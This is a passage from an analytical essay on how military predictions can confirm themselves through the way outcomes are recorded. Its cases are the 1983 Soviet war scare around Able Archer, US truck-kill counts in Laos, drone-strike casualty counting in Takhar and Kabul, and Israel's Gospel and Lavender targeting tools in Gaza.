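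No source shows that the model's output changed a decision. Fischer comes closest, reporting that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and that the alert followed within months. But his source for the estimate was a newspaper article, and he called the estimate "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning" and wrote that the origins of the alert were unclear. Gordievsky, who had no first-hand knowledge of those origins, blamed Reagan's rhetoric and Soviet paranoia. In a 1988 estimate, American intelligence analysts considered it possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

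The board's declassified report contains a statement, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But the board concluded that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking.

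### Able Archer 83

Each autumn NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff acted out a war by exchanging messages. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, NATO's commanders asked their political leaders for permission for "initial limited use of nuclear weapons", received it, and launched the simulated strike on 9 November. When that failed to stop the invasion, they proposed and simulated a larger nuclear attack.

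The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Several accounts, including British and American intelligence reports from the time, give 2 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects these dates using a US Air Force after-action report. The board thought the Soviets expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November, which may explain why their forces reacted before it began.

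Able Archer 83 would have set off several of the indicators in the later KGB catalogue:

- **Large exercises.** Able Archer ended a series of NATO manoeuvres called Autumn Forge.
- **Troop movements by air.** During the series, the United States flew 16,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.
- **Protective equipment.** Staff put on suits against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and moved to an alternative headquarters.
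- **New communications.** NATO tried out a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons, in which it had trained more than 50 officers in October.

The exercise also moved NATO's imaginary forces through each stage of alert, starting from normal readiness, whereas in earlier years they had started at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The catalogue dates from a year later, but the February 1983 telegram to the London station had already described nuclear consultations within NATO as probably one stage of immediate preparation for an attack.

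On the evening of 2 November the Soviet command in East Germany put its fighter-bomber divisions on heightened alert. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were standing by. The Soviet air army in Poland also went on alert, and American intelligence later reported that this "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The board lists further measures, including helicopter flights that carried nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the air forces stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

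On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to KGB and GRU stations in Western Europe. Gordievsky recalled that the telegrams reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. American forces had not gone on alert.

### Perroots's choice

Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. On the morning of 5 November he read a report of the alert in East Germany and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of the real American forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but the evidence did not justify raising readiness. He described the exchange in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memo he wrote on retiring.

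At that moment NATO was pretending to be at "State Orange", one of its stages of alert. Gordievsky later reported that Moscow's analysts expected the West to attack from exactly this stage. If Minter had raised the alert, Soviet intelligence would have seen crews return to their bases and ground staff load real weapons, and Moscow had asked its stations to look for an alert. Soviet officers could easily have taken this response to their own alert for the start of the attack they had predicted. Any further Soviet preparation would then have convinced the Americans that they had been right to raise the alert, so the reaction route would have worked in both directions.

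The Americans did nothing in response to the alert, and no attack followed. By 11 November the Soviet forces had evidently ended the alert, and their aircraft in East Germany returned to normal training. This single case cannot show what would have happened if Minter had acted. But if he had acted and Soviet aircraft had stayed armed for another month, the Americans could never have learned that the alert would otherwise have ended within days.

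Perroots was also lucky not to have known more at the time. The report that the air army in Poland had prepared to use nuclear weapons reached him only in December, and he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised Minter had he known. Knowing more about the Soviet alert without understanding the fear behind it might have led to a worse decision. Senior CIA staff who answered the memo worried that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert "that could have serious escalatory consequences". The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department removed the memo and this reply from its official history in 2025, four years after publishing them.

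### Was the danger real?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. One reason was that Soviet war plans had long assumed NATO would attack under cover of a large exercise. Another was that Moscow ordered many of its measures in secret, which would have made little sense if the war scare had been only propaganda to stop the new missiles. The National Security Archive also cites an analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises from a confidential Soviet military journal, according to which "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and real preparation for a large attack.

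Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth, and that questions about Soviet perceptions need Eastern bloc sources. The East German defence minister showed no alarm when he briefed his country's leader on Able Archer. The East German military's report attributed the imaginary nuclear war to the exercise's aims, not to NATO's view of the world. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, recalled that commanders knew NATO was only exercising. Andrian Danilevich, the general staff's main adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there was never a "war scare". Miles also agrees with a 1984 American estimate that a country expecting a nuclear attack would have alerted far more than some air units.

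Both bodies of evidence have weaknesses. The generals spoke years later, when they had reason to present themselves as level-headed. The East German and Czechoslovak reports date from the time, but the people who wrote them would not have decided whether to launch Soviet missiles. The board inferred Soviet leaders' fears from their forces' actions, and it admitted that it was hard to gauge how deep the concern ran. Schaefer and colleagues include a partial change of mind by Fischer, who had concluded in 1997 that the scare was real. After reading the East German files, he wrote that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had "mesmerized" most commentators, himself above all.

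Much of the disagreement disappears when the air units and the leadership are considered separately. There is good evidence that some Soviet air units prepared for a possible nuclear war. Miles points out that the reports about aircraft in East Germany do not prove that anyone loaded live nuclear weapons, but the December report from Poland and the helicopter flights remain as evidence. There is much less evidence that the leadership expected an attack that week. Most likely, the armed forces took a serious precaution because they distrusted large exercises, and their leaders were anxious but not about to strike first.

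Miles also mentions a safeguard separate from RYaN. According to General Geli Batenin of the general staff, Soviet officers listened every hour to the test signal on NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognise a real order. If so, the military could check the prediction of an attack against evidence that neither the stations' reports nor Moscow's demands could distort.

### How far the two loops closed

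For a time, at least between Moscow and London, Soviet fear of an attack fed on itself. Moscow demanded signs of war, the London station sent reports, and headquarters treated them as support for the fear. Reports of blood drives could support the claim that NATO was preparing for war, but the claim that it would soon attack became harder to believe with each quiet month. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that more than two years without an attack had probably helped to change minds in Moscow. By early 1985 hardly anyone in the KGB took the threat seriously, and when the acting head of the London station raised RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow, the friend swore at him. The case for a similar feedback loop involving the computer model is much weaker, since nobody has shown that its scores led to any action.

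NATO's exercise helped to cause a Soviet alert, but the alert did not cause an American one. Soviet precautions did begin to look like a threat in Washington. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent Reagan "a rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness, including a switch from making tractors to making tanks. Casey's staff suggested that the Soviets might be acting out of fear, but most American analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board criticised the analysts because their disbelief left the United States careless about how its exercises looked from Moscow. The same disbelief probably made an American counter-alert less likely.

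Reagan's response would have weakened the outer loop. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The monthly RYaN reports nevertheless continued until April 1989. One from September 1987, on indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack, discussed the elimination of intermediate-range missiles.

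## How US strikes were counted, from the Ho Chi Minh Trail to Kabul

The recording route, in which the side that acts on a prediction also labels the outcome, has been a problem for American forces for more than fifty years. It first arose when they counted trucks in Laos, and again when they counted dead men in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan.

### From a sensor to a burning truck

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of southern Laos. From late 1967 the US Air Force watched the trail with Igloo White, a system of sensors, relay aircraft and computers. Some sensors detected ground vibrations, and others were microphones, many of them hung in trees. Wind, thunder and animals also set them off, and frogs were a particular nuisance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo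 White* (2004).

*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an Air Force history, describes how a detection became a strike. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along known or suspected roads. When something set off a string, a relay aircraft passed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts worked out the trucks' number, direction and speed. For example, a convoy that took six minutes to cover the two kilometres between two strings was travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, so it would reach a bend five kilometres beyond the second string in fifteen minutes. Controllers sent the bend's coordinates to fighter-bombers, which could scatter small bombs over the area when the convoy was due, even in the dark or through cloud.

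The crews often saw nothing but their own bombs going off. Air Force general William Evans told reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks", so the aircraft bombed a whole area. Alton Slay, the general in charge of operations for the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove this kind of bombing had destroyed "a single truck".

Most claims came from the AC-130, a slow, heavily armed aircraft with night-vision and infrared equipment. Its crews usually found their own targets, although the computer centre directed them to some. In the dry season of 1970–71 they received credit for 12,741 of the nearly 21,000 trucks that the Air Force first claimed to have destroyed or damaged.

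A truck generally counted as killed if it caught fire or exploded. One commander, William Fairbrother, insisted that his crews did not claim a truck if it "didn't blow or burn." But the North Vietnamese put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, and when gunfire ignited the fuel, the blaze blinded the infrared sensors and looked like a new kill. AC-130 crews made videotapes to support their claims, but photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck.

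In the dry season of 1969–70, the Air Force also sent aircraft at dawn to photograph stretches of road where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The Air Force left its total unchanged because the crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, clouds sometimes delayed the flights by a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. Each explanation is plausible, but together they let the Air Force count photographs of wrecks as support for its claims without counting photographs of empty roads against them.

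The analysts then used these claims to estimate how much cargo had got through. For the first campaign, which began in November 1968, they assumed that the enemy had lost 2.09 tons of supplies with each destroyed truck and 0.52 tons with each damaged one. They also assigned a tonnage to every fire and secondary explosion at a supply dump, and subtracted the total from what they thought had entered Laos. They concluded that only 18% of the cargo had reached South Vietnam and the rest had been destroyed, stored or used along the way.

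Their count of the dead relied even less on observation. They assumed that air attacks had killed 5% of the 85,900 soldiers who entered the trail, or 4,295 people. For the drivers, gunners and labourers who worked there, they multiplied the number of bombs dropped on each kind of target by the deaths each bomb would probably cause. The total was 20,723. A bomb that fell on empty forest still added to the count if its listed target was a truck or a gun. Nalty calls the calculation "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Seventh Air Force later abandoned it.

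### More trucks destroyed than North Vietnam had

Other agencies could check the truck claims against North Vietnam's supply of trucks. The country made few or none of its own, so American intelligence tried to count the vehicles arriving from the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) compares those imports with the losses.

Washington's analysts already distrusted the pilots' figures, so they counted only three quarters of the trucks reported destroyed and one quarter of those reported damaged. (Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a larger discount, with three quarters of the claims thrown out.) Even after this discount, the figures were inconsistent.

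| Trucks, 1965–71 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported destroyed by aircraft | 54,319 |
| Losses after the discount | Nearly 48,000 |
| Estimated imports | 36,400 |
| North Vietnam's stock in the early years of the war | 10,000–12,000 |
| North Vietnam's stock in early 1972 | 18,000–23,000 |

If North Vietnam began with 12,000 trucks and imported 36,400, the discounted losses would have left it with almost none, but its stock had roughly doubled. To end with even 18,000, it could have lost only about 30,000 trucks from all causes, including accidents and worn-out engines. The Air Force had claimed nearly twice as many from bombing alone. The CIA acknowledged that its import figures might be too low, but imports would have had to be about 24,000 trucks higher for all the reported kills to be possible.

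The gap was most obvious in 1971, when the Air Force reported destroying almost 18,000 trucks, far more than in any earlier year. That October, about 6,000 trucks stood in storage parks in the north of North Vietnam, the most American intelligence had ever noted there. Floods may have kept some of them from moving south.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the claims. Mark found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos, so the claims were at least not absurd. But if North Vietnam had lost as many trucks as it imported, its stock would have stayed level. A rise in imports could also mean either that bombing had destroyed many trucks or that North Vietnam was preparing an offensive. Nalty points out that most of the Soviet trucks ordered in 1971 arrived at least six weeks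 before North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972.

Senior officers and analysts could also interpret very different events as signs that the bombing was working. William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, took the lack of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as conclusive proof that it had worked, though he doubted the truck count and said that the claims had at times been double the number of trucks North Vietnam had. After North Vietnam invaded a year later, the analyst Herman Gilster suggested that it might have attacked because the bombing was working so well that its stockpiles in the South would soon run too low. Either explanation could have been right, but if both a quiet spring and an invasion count as evidence that bombing works, neither is much of a test. The CIA preferred to judge the campaign by whether the enemy in South Vietnam could still fight when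 it chose to, and thought that it could.

Igloo White is only a partial example of a self-fulfilling prediction error. The trail was full of trucks, so many of the predictions about convoys must have been correct. The counting rules mainly exaggerated what the strikes achieved. They could also have hidden false alarms, because a strike on a herd of animals might start a fire that could be counted as a destroyed truck, but nobody knows how often this happened. The published totals do not separate the trucks that sensors found from those that aircrews found. Computers helped to find and track convoys, but people ordered the strikes, reported the kills and chose the counting rules.

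### Men of military age

In its later drone campaigns, the United States sometimes carried out signature strikes, which targeted unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. According to the ACLU, State Department officials complained that the CIA seemed to take any "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. If a strike is aimed at a named person, the attackers can discover their mistake when that person appears alive somewhere else. After a strike on an unnamed person, they can only compare the body with their own idea of what a militant looks like.

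The way the government counted the dead may have made such mistakes harder to see. The New York Times' *Secret ‘Kill List’ Tests Obama’s Principles* (2012) drew on interviews with three dozen current and former advisers to President Barack Obama. According to several officials, Obama had accepted a method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, adds that the Bush administration was thought to have devised the method, and that some officials complained about it to the White House.

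Officials defended the rule by arguing that people who spend time in terrorist hideouts are probably up to no good, according to The Week's *Obama's terrorist 'kill list'*. This may often be true, but it assumes that the place was a hideout, which the count ought to check. The attackers believed it was a hideout because of the same intelligence that led to the strike. If that intelligence was wrong, the men there had no connection with a hideout, but they still counted as combatants under the rule.

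The category was also vague. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American military doctrine does not define "military-age male". In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, where soldiers could require all "fighting-age" men to give fingerprints or other biometric data, the term covered anyone from fifteen to seventy.

In July 2016 the US government published an estimate that 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, and it denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant. It did not list the strikes individually, so outsiders could not check how it had classified the dead. Most articles about the rule repeat one passage in The New York Times, which relied on anonymous officials, so the evidence for the rule is weaker than the number of articles suggests. The rule may have applied only to some strikes, or the government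 may have changed it before 2016.

### What the rule does to the numbers

Suppose drone strikes kill 100 men of military age. The government records each as a combatant unless somebody later proves he was a civilian, which happens for one civilian in ten. If 50 of the men were combatants, the government identifies five of the 50 civilians and records 95 combatants. If only 20 were combatants, it identifies eight of the 80 civilians and records 92.

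| Real combatants among 100 dead | Recorded, if proof surfaces for one civilian in ten | Recorded, if proof surfaces for half of them | Recorded, if proof surfaces for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| 20 | 92 | 60 | 20 |
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 |

If proof of civilian status surfaces for one dead civilian in ten, the recorded precision of the strikes is at least 90%, even if they never hit a combatant. Each ten-point rise in true precision raises the recorded figure by only one point. If C of the 100 dead are combatants and q is the share of civilians for whom proof surfaces, the government records 100 − q(100 − C) combatants. Someone who knew q could calculate C from the record. If q is unknown, eight men cleared out of 100 could mean 80 civilians with q at 10%, or 16 civilians with q at 50%.

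The value of q depends largely on how thoroughly strikes are investigated. If the attackers send nobody to the site and the area is too dangerous for reporters, q will be close to zero. A campaign can therefore seem to improve only because its strikes are investigated less. In the example with 20 real combatants, raising that number to 50 through better intelligence would raise the recorded figure from 92 to 95. Halving the share of civilians who are cleared, with no change in intelligence, would raise it to 96.

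In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that for nearly a year there had not been "a single collateral death". ProPublica reports that, according to The New York Times, this counting rule allowed him to say so. The rule would not have hidden the deaths of women or young children, so the official count could have matched his claim only if the strikes had killed none of them or nobody had reported their deaths. There is a similar dispute over Israeli counts of the dead in Gaza.

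### Takhar, 2010

On 2 September 2010, an American air attack hit a convoy of election campaigners in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country, announced it had attacked Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. Local people said the man in the car was Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate.

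The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, investigated the attack. In *The Takhar attack*, Clark concluded that intelligence failures had led American special forces to kill Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The special forces had been following a mobile phone that they believed Amin was using. They told Clark that Amin and Amanullah were the same man, and that they had been tracking telephones rather than names. But Michael Semple, an expert on the Taliban, found Amin alive in Pakistan the following year and interviewed him. ISAF continued to say that it had killed the right person.

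To the attackers, the strike had gone as planned. They had followed a phone, hit the car it was in and killed the man carrying it. This confirmed that they had found the phone, but not that it was Amin's. When people who had known Amanullah for years said that he was the dead man, their testimony should have counted against the identification, but the attackers could treat the name as Amin's alias.

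The case fits the recording route well, because the side that made the prediction also decided who the dead man was. There is strong evidence that the identification was wrong, although the military disputed this. It is unknown whether the mistake distorted later assessments, but it could have if analysts treated the other numbers on Amanullah's phone as Amin's contacts. Machines intercepted the calls and located the phone, but there is no public evidence that a program made the decisive error of judging Amanullah and Amin to be the same man.

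The error could be corrected only because Amanullah had lived openly, so many people could say who he was, and because the military had named its target. If ISAF had announced only that it had killed ten insurgents, Semple would have had no name to trace.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. Three days after the bombing, a strike cell in Qatar decided that Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker who drove a white Corolla, was a threat and followed him across Kabul, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

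The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours. Ahmadi picked up colleagues, visited the office of the American charity where he worked, and loaded containers of water to take home. The people watching thought he might be carrying explosives. As he parked at his house that afternoon, a drone fired a missile at the car. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two.

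Observers then saw what they took for a second, larger explosion. The military announced that "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosives. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it "righteous" and said that at least one of the dead had worked for Islamic State. The military later concluded that the car had held no bomb and that a gas tank had more likely caused the blast.

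A second explosion is evidence of a bomb, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a car full of explosives would produce a second explosion 90% of the time when hit, and a harmless car parked among fuel and gas tanks would do so 30% of the time. Someone who thought the chance of a bomb was 50% before the strike should raise it to 75% after the second blast. A gas tank does not normally explode on its own, so the strike may have created the evidence that seemed to justify it. Analysts had also treated secondary explosions on the Ho Chi Minh Trail as proof of destroyed supplies.

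Reporters reached the house quickly, spoke to Ahmadi's family and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage of him filling the containers with water. On 17 September, a week after The New York Times published this evidence, the military admitted the strike was a mistake. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, then ordered a second review by people outside the strike planners' chain of command. Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, led it.

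Said presented the findings in November after his team interviewed 29 people, but the full report is classified. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him attributing the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the house, but nobody watching noticed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

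Most of the error was ordinary confirmation bias. Said's team could see from the same data that the strike cell's interpretation was wrong, so the surveillance itself had not produced a false but convincing record. The comparison is a little unfair to the strike cell, as Said acknowledged in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, because he had weeks and they had hours. His team also knew from the start that Ahmadi was innocent. The case came closest to a self-fulfilling prediction error in the days after the strike, when the second explosion and the military's announcement made the assessment look correct. The known mistakes were made by people interpreting drone video, and Said did not blame a program for choosing Ahmadi in his published findings.

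The counting rule that The New York Times described in 2012 could have hidden part of this error. If the government had applied it in Kabul with a minimum age of fifteen, it would have counted Ahmadi, the two other men and a sixteen-year-old boy as combatants until someone proved otherwise. It would still have counted the six younger children as civilians. If Ahmadi had been driving with three adult colleagues on a remote road, the government could have recorded four dead militants and a car bomb.

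Said repeatedly warned reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he considered "very unique", carried out in a hurry and under a severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the basic method of choosing targets. Said's warning is reasonable, since a single case cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But the strike was also unusual because it took place in a capital city, within reach of reporters, and killed a man whose employer could explain what he had been doing all day. Few people can check a strike in a remote valley, so the lack of similar scandals there is weak evidence that the targeting was better.

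## Israel's target-selection systems in Gaza

People made the decisive mistakes in Takhar and Kabul, but several Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza a program marked tens of thousands of people as probable militants, and that soldiers bombed many of them at home after hardly any further checks. The Israeli military denies this. If the officers are right, the campaign had many elements of a self-fulfilling prediction error, though there is little evidence for some of them.

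The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostage. Israel bombed Gaza and later invaded it. Israeli intelligence staff used a tool called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to look for buildings and other objects to attack, and another called Lavender to look for people to attack.

### The Gospel

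Israel's military, the IDF (2024), describes the Gospel as a tool that combines large datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the military directorate that uses it draws on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements. The Washington Post reports that the Gospel is built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets.

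The main gain was speed in finding targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

For some targets, a link to Hamas was easy to find. A former intelligence official quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* said that every building in Gaza had "something of Hamas in it", so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could do so. Another source described looking for high-rises with half a floor that analysts could attribute to Hamas. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Sources said that the army bombed these largely to make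 civilians put pressure on Hamas. If the former official is even roughly right, high-rises picked at random would also have passed a check for links to Hamas, so an analyst's approval is weak evidence that the suggestion was good.

### Lavender

The main source on Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Its developers gave it data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned what these people had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else.

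Three people familiar with the systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people in this way. They said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed their address and phone number, or were mentioned in Hamas files.

Lavender gave people ratings, and somebody had to choose the threshold above which a person was flagged. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that it flagged 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. "They really shouted at us," B. said of the pressure to find more. Another source, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when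 targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. On these accounts, the demand for targets helped determine how many people the army treated as militants.

The war may also have distorted the ratings. By late November 2023 it had displaced 1.7 million people, and one source said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in wartime. Moving house and switching phones may have helped to distinguish militants in peacetime, but most of the population was now doing both. Unless the developers adjusted for this, the bombing would have raised the scores of people who had nothing to do with Hamas. It is not known whether the developers did.

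The officers' most serious claim is that, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for a rating or the intelligence behind it. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man, because the groups' military wings had no women. If this is true, it goes beyond automation bias, because the army told its officers to trust the machine.

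The Washington Post describes more varied checks. Vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Lavender's predictions had needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts, but from the start of the war they needed only one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. The checks probably differed between units and from week to week.

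The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, then stopped mainly to save bombs. But others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and the lists of people to track grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. If E. is right, Lavender may have led to far fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

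### The military's denial

In a statement reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF states that a human analyst identifies every target, an authorised officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It adds that neither tool may be the only basis for a target.

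The dispute may arise partly because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if soldiers broke the directives or commanders relaxed them.

The claim that the military does not try to predict who is a militant is harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021. +972 Magazine obtained a recording in which he says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The military's description of the Gospel has changed. OPB reported that the military said in late 2023 it was using AI to select many targets in real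 time, but the military now says its tools do not select targets.

There is therefore good evidence that Israel had a program that scored people. The evidence that soldiers relied on the score alone is weaker, because it comes from anonymous officers in two investigations, some of whom may have spoken to both outlets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. According to The Washington Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions.

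### The 10% error rate

The officers said that before the army approved Lavender's lists, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and judged 90% of them correct. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked.

If the staff judged the sample from intelligence files, as the account suggests, rather than by counting bodies after a strike, the bombing could not have made the flags look correct. The sample of 300 names was also large enough that, allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure would be between about 87% and 93%.

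The meaning of "correct" is much less clear. +972 Magazine first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police and civil defence workers. Suppose 270 people in a sample of 300 were affiliated with Hamas, but one in five of those worked only for its civilian government. Then 216 of the 300 were members of the military wing, and the error rate by that standard was 28%.

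The staff may also have checked Lavender's ratings against the same evidence that produced them. If a man's name in a Hamas file raised his rating, and a reviewer then found the same file and marked the rating as correct, the check would confirm the rating even if he had left Hamas years earlier. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

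The 90% figure also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose 90% of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were fighters, and the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, of whom 60% were fighters. The list of 37,000 would contain 28,200 fighters, or 76%. Officers who quoted the earlier check would think the error rate was 10% when it was 24%.

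Some errors happened after Lavender had flagged someone. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed whoever now had it. Checking whether the name on the list belonged to a militant would not have caught these errors. American forces in Takhar had also tracked a phone and mistaken its user for someone else.

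### Who counted as a Hamas operative

A source who worked with Lavender's data science team told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. This could lead the program to misidentify people outside these groups as well. Civil defence workers may phone many strangers, keep odd hours and travel to bomb sites. A program that learns to associate these habits with militants will give high ratings to other people who share them, such as ambulance drivers or aid workers.

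A loose definition can also hide the errors it causes. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition as the developers, they would have marked a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result. This would be a form of the recording route, because the checking rules would have favoured the prediction even before a strike. The source's account supports the claim that the training labels were too broad, but nobody has reported which definition the checkers used.

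The IDF could have made the problem worse by retraining Lavender on people already flagged or killed. There is no public evidence that it did. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, but does not explain what it adds or how it verifies the data.

### What the army learned from a strike

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. According to the Lavender investigation, republished in full by Green Social Thought, the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the officers moved on without knowing whether they had killed the target.

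One source recalled a target who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved his family to another house before the air force bombed at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

If this account is right, most strikes on junior targets produced no information about the target, so they did not falsely confirm the flag. But they could have helped the program's reputation about as much as false confirmations would have. B. said the system had "proven itself", although without the later checks its record consisted mainly of the October sample and an absence of reported mistakes.

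### Two ways of counting dead militants

Israel published totals of the militants it said it had killed. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, collected these claims.

| Date | Militants killed, according to Israeli officials |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 10,000 |
| December 2023 | 7,860 |
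| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later |
| August 2024 | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" |
| January 2025 | 20,000 |

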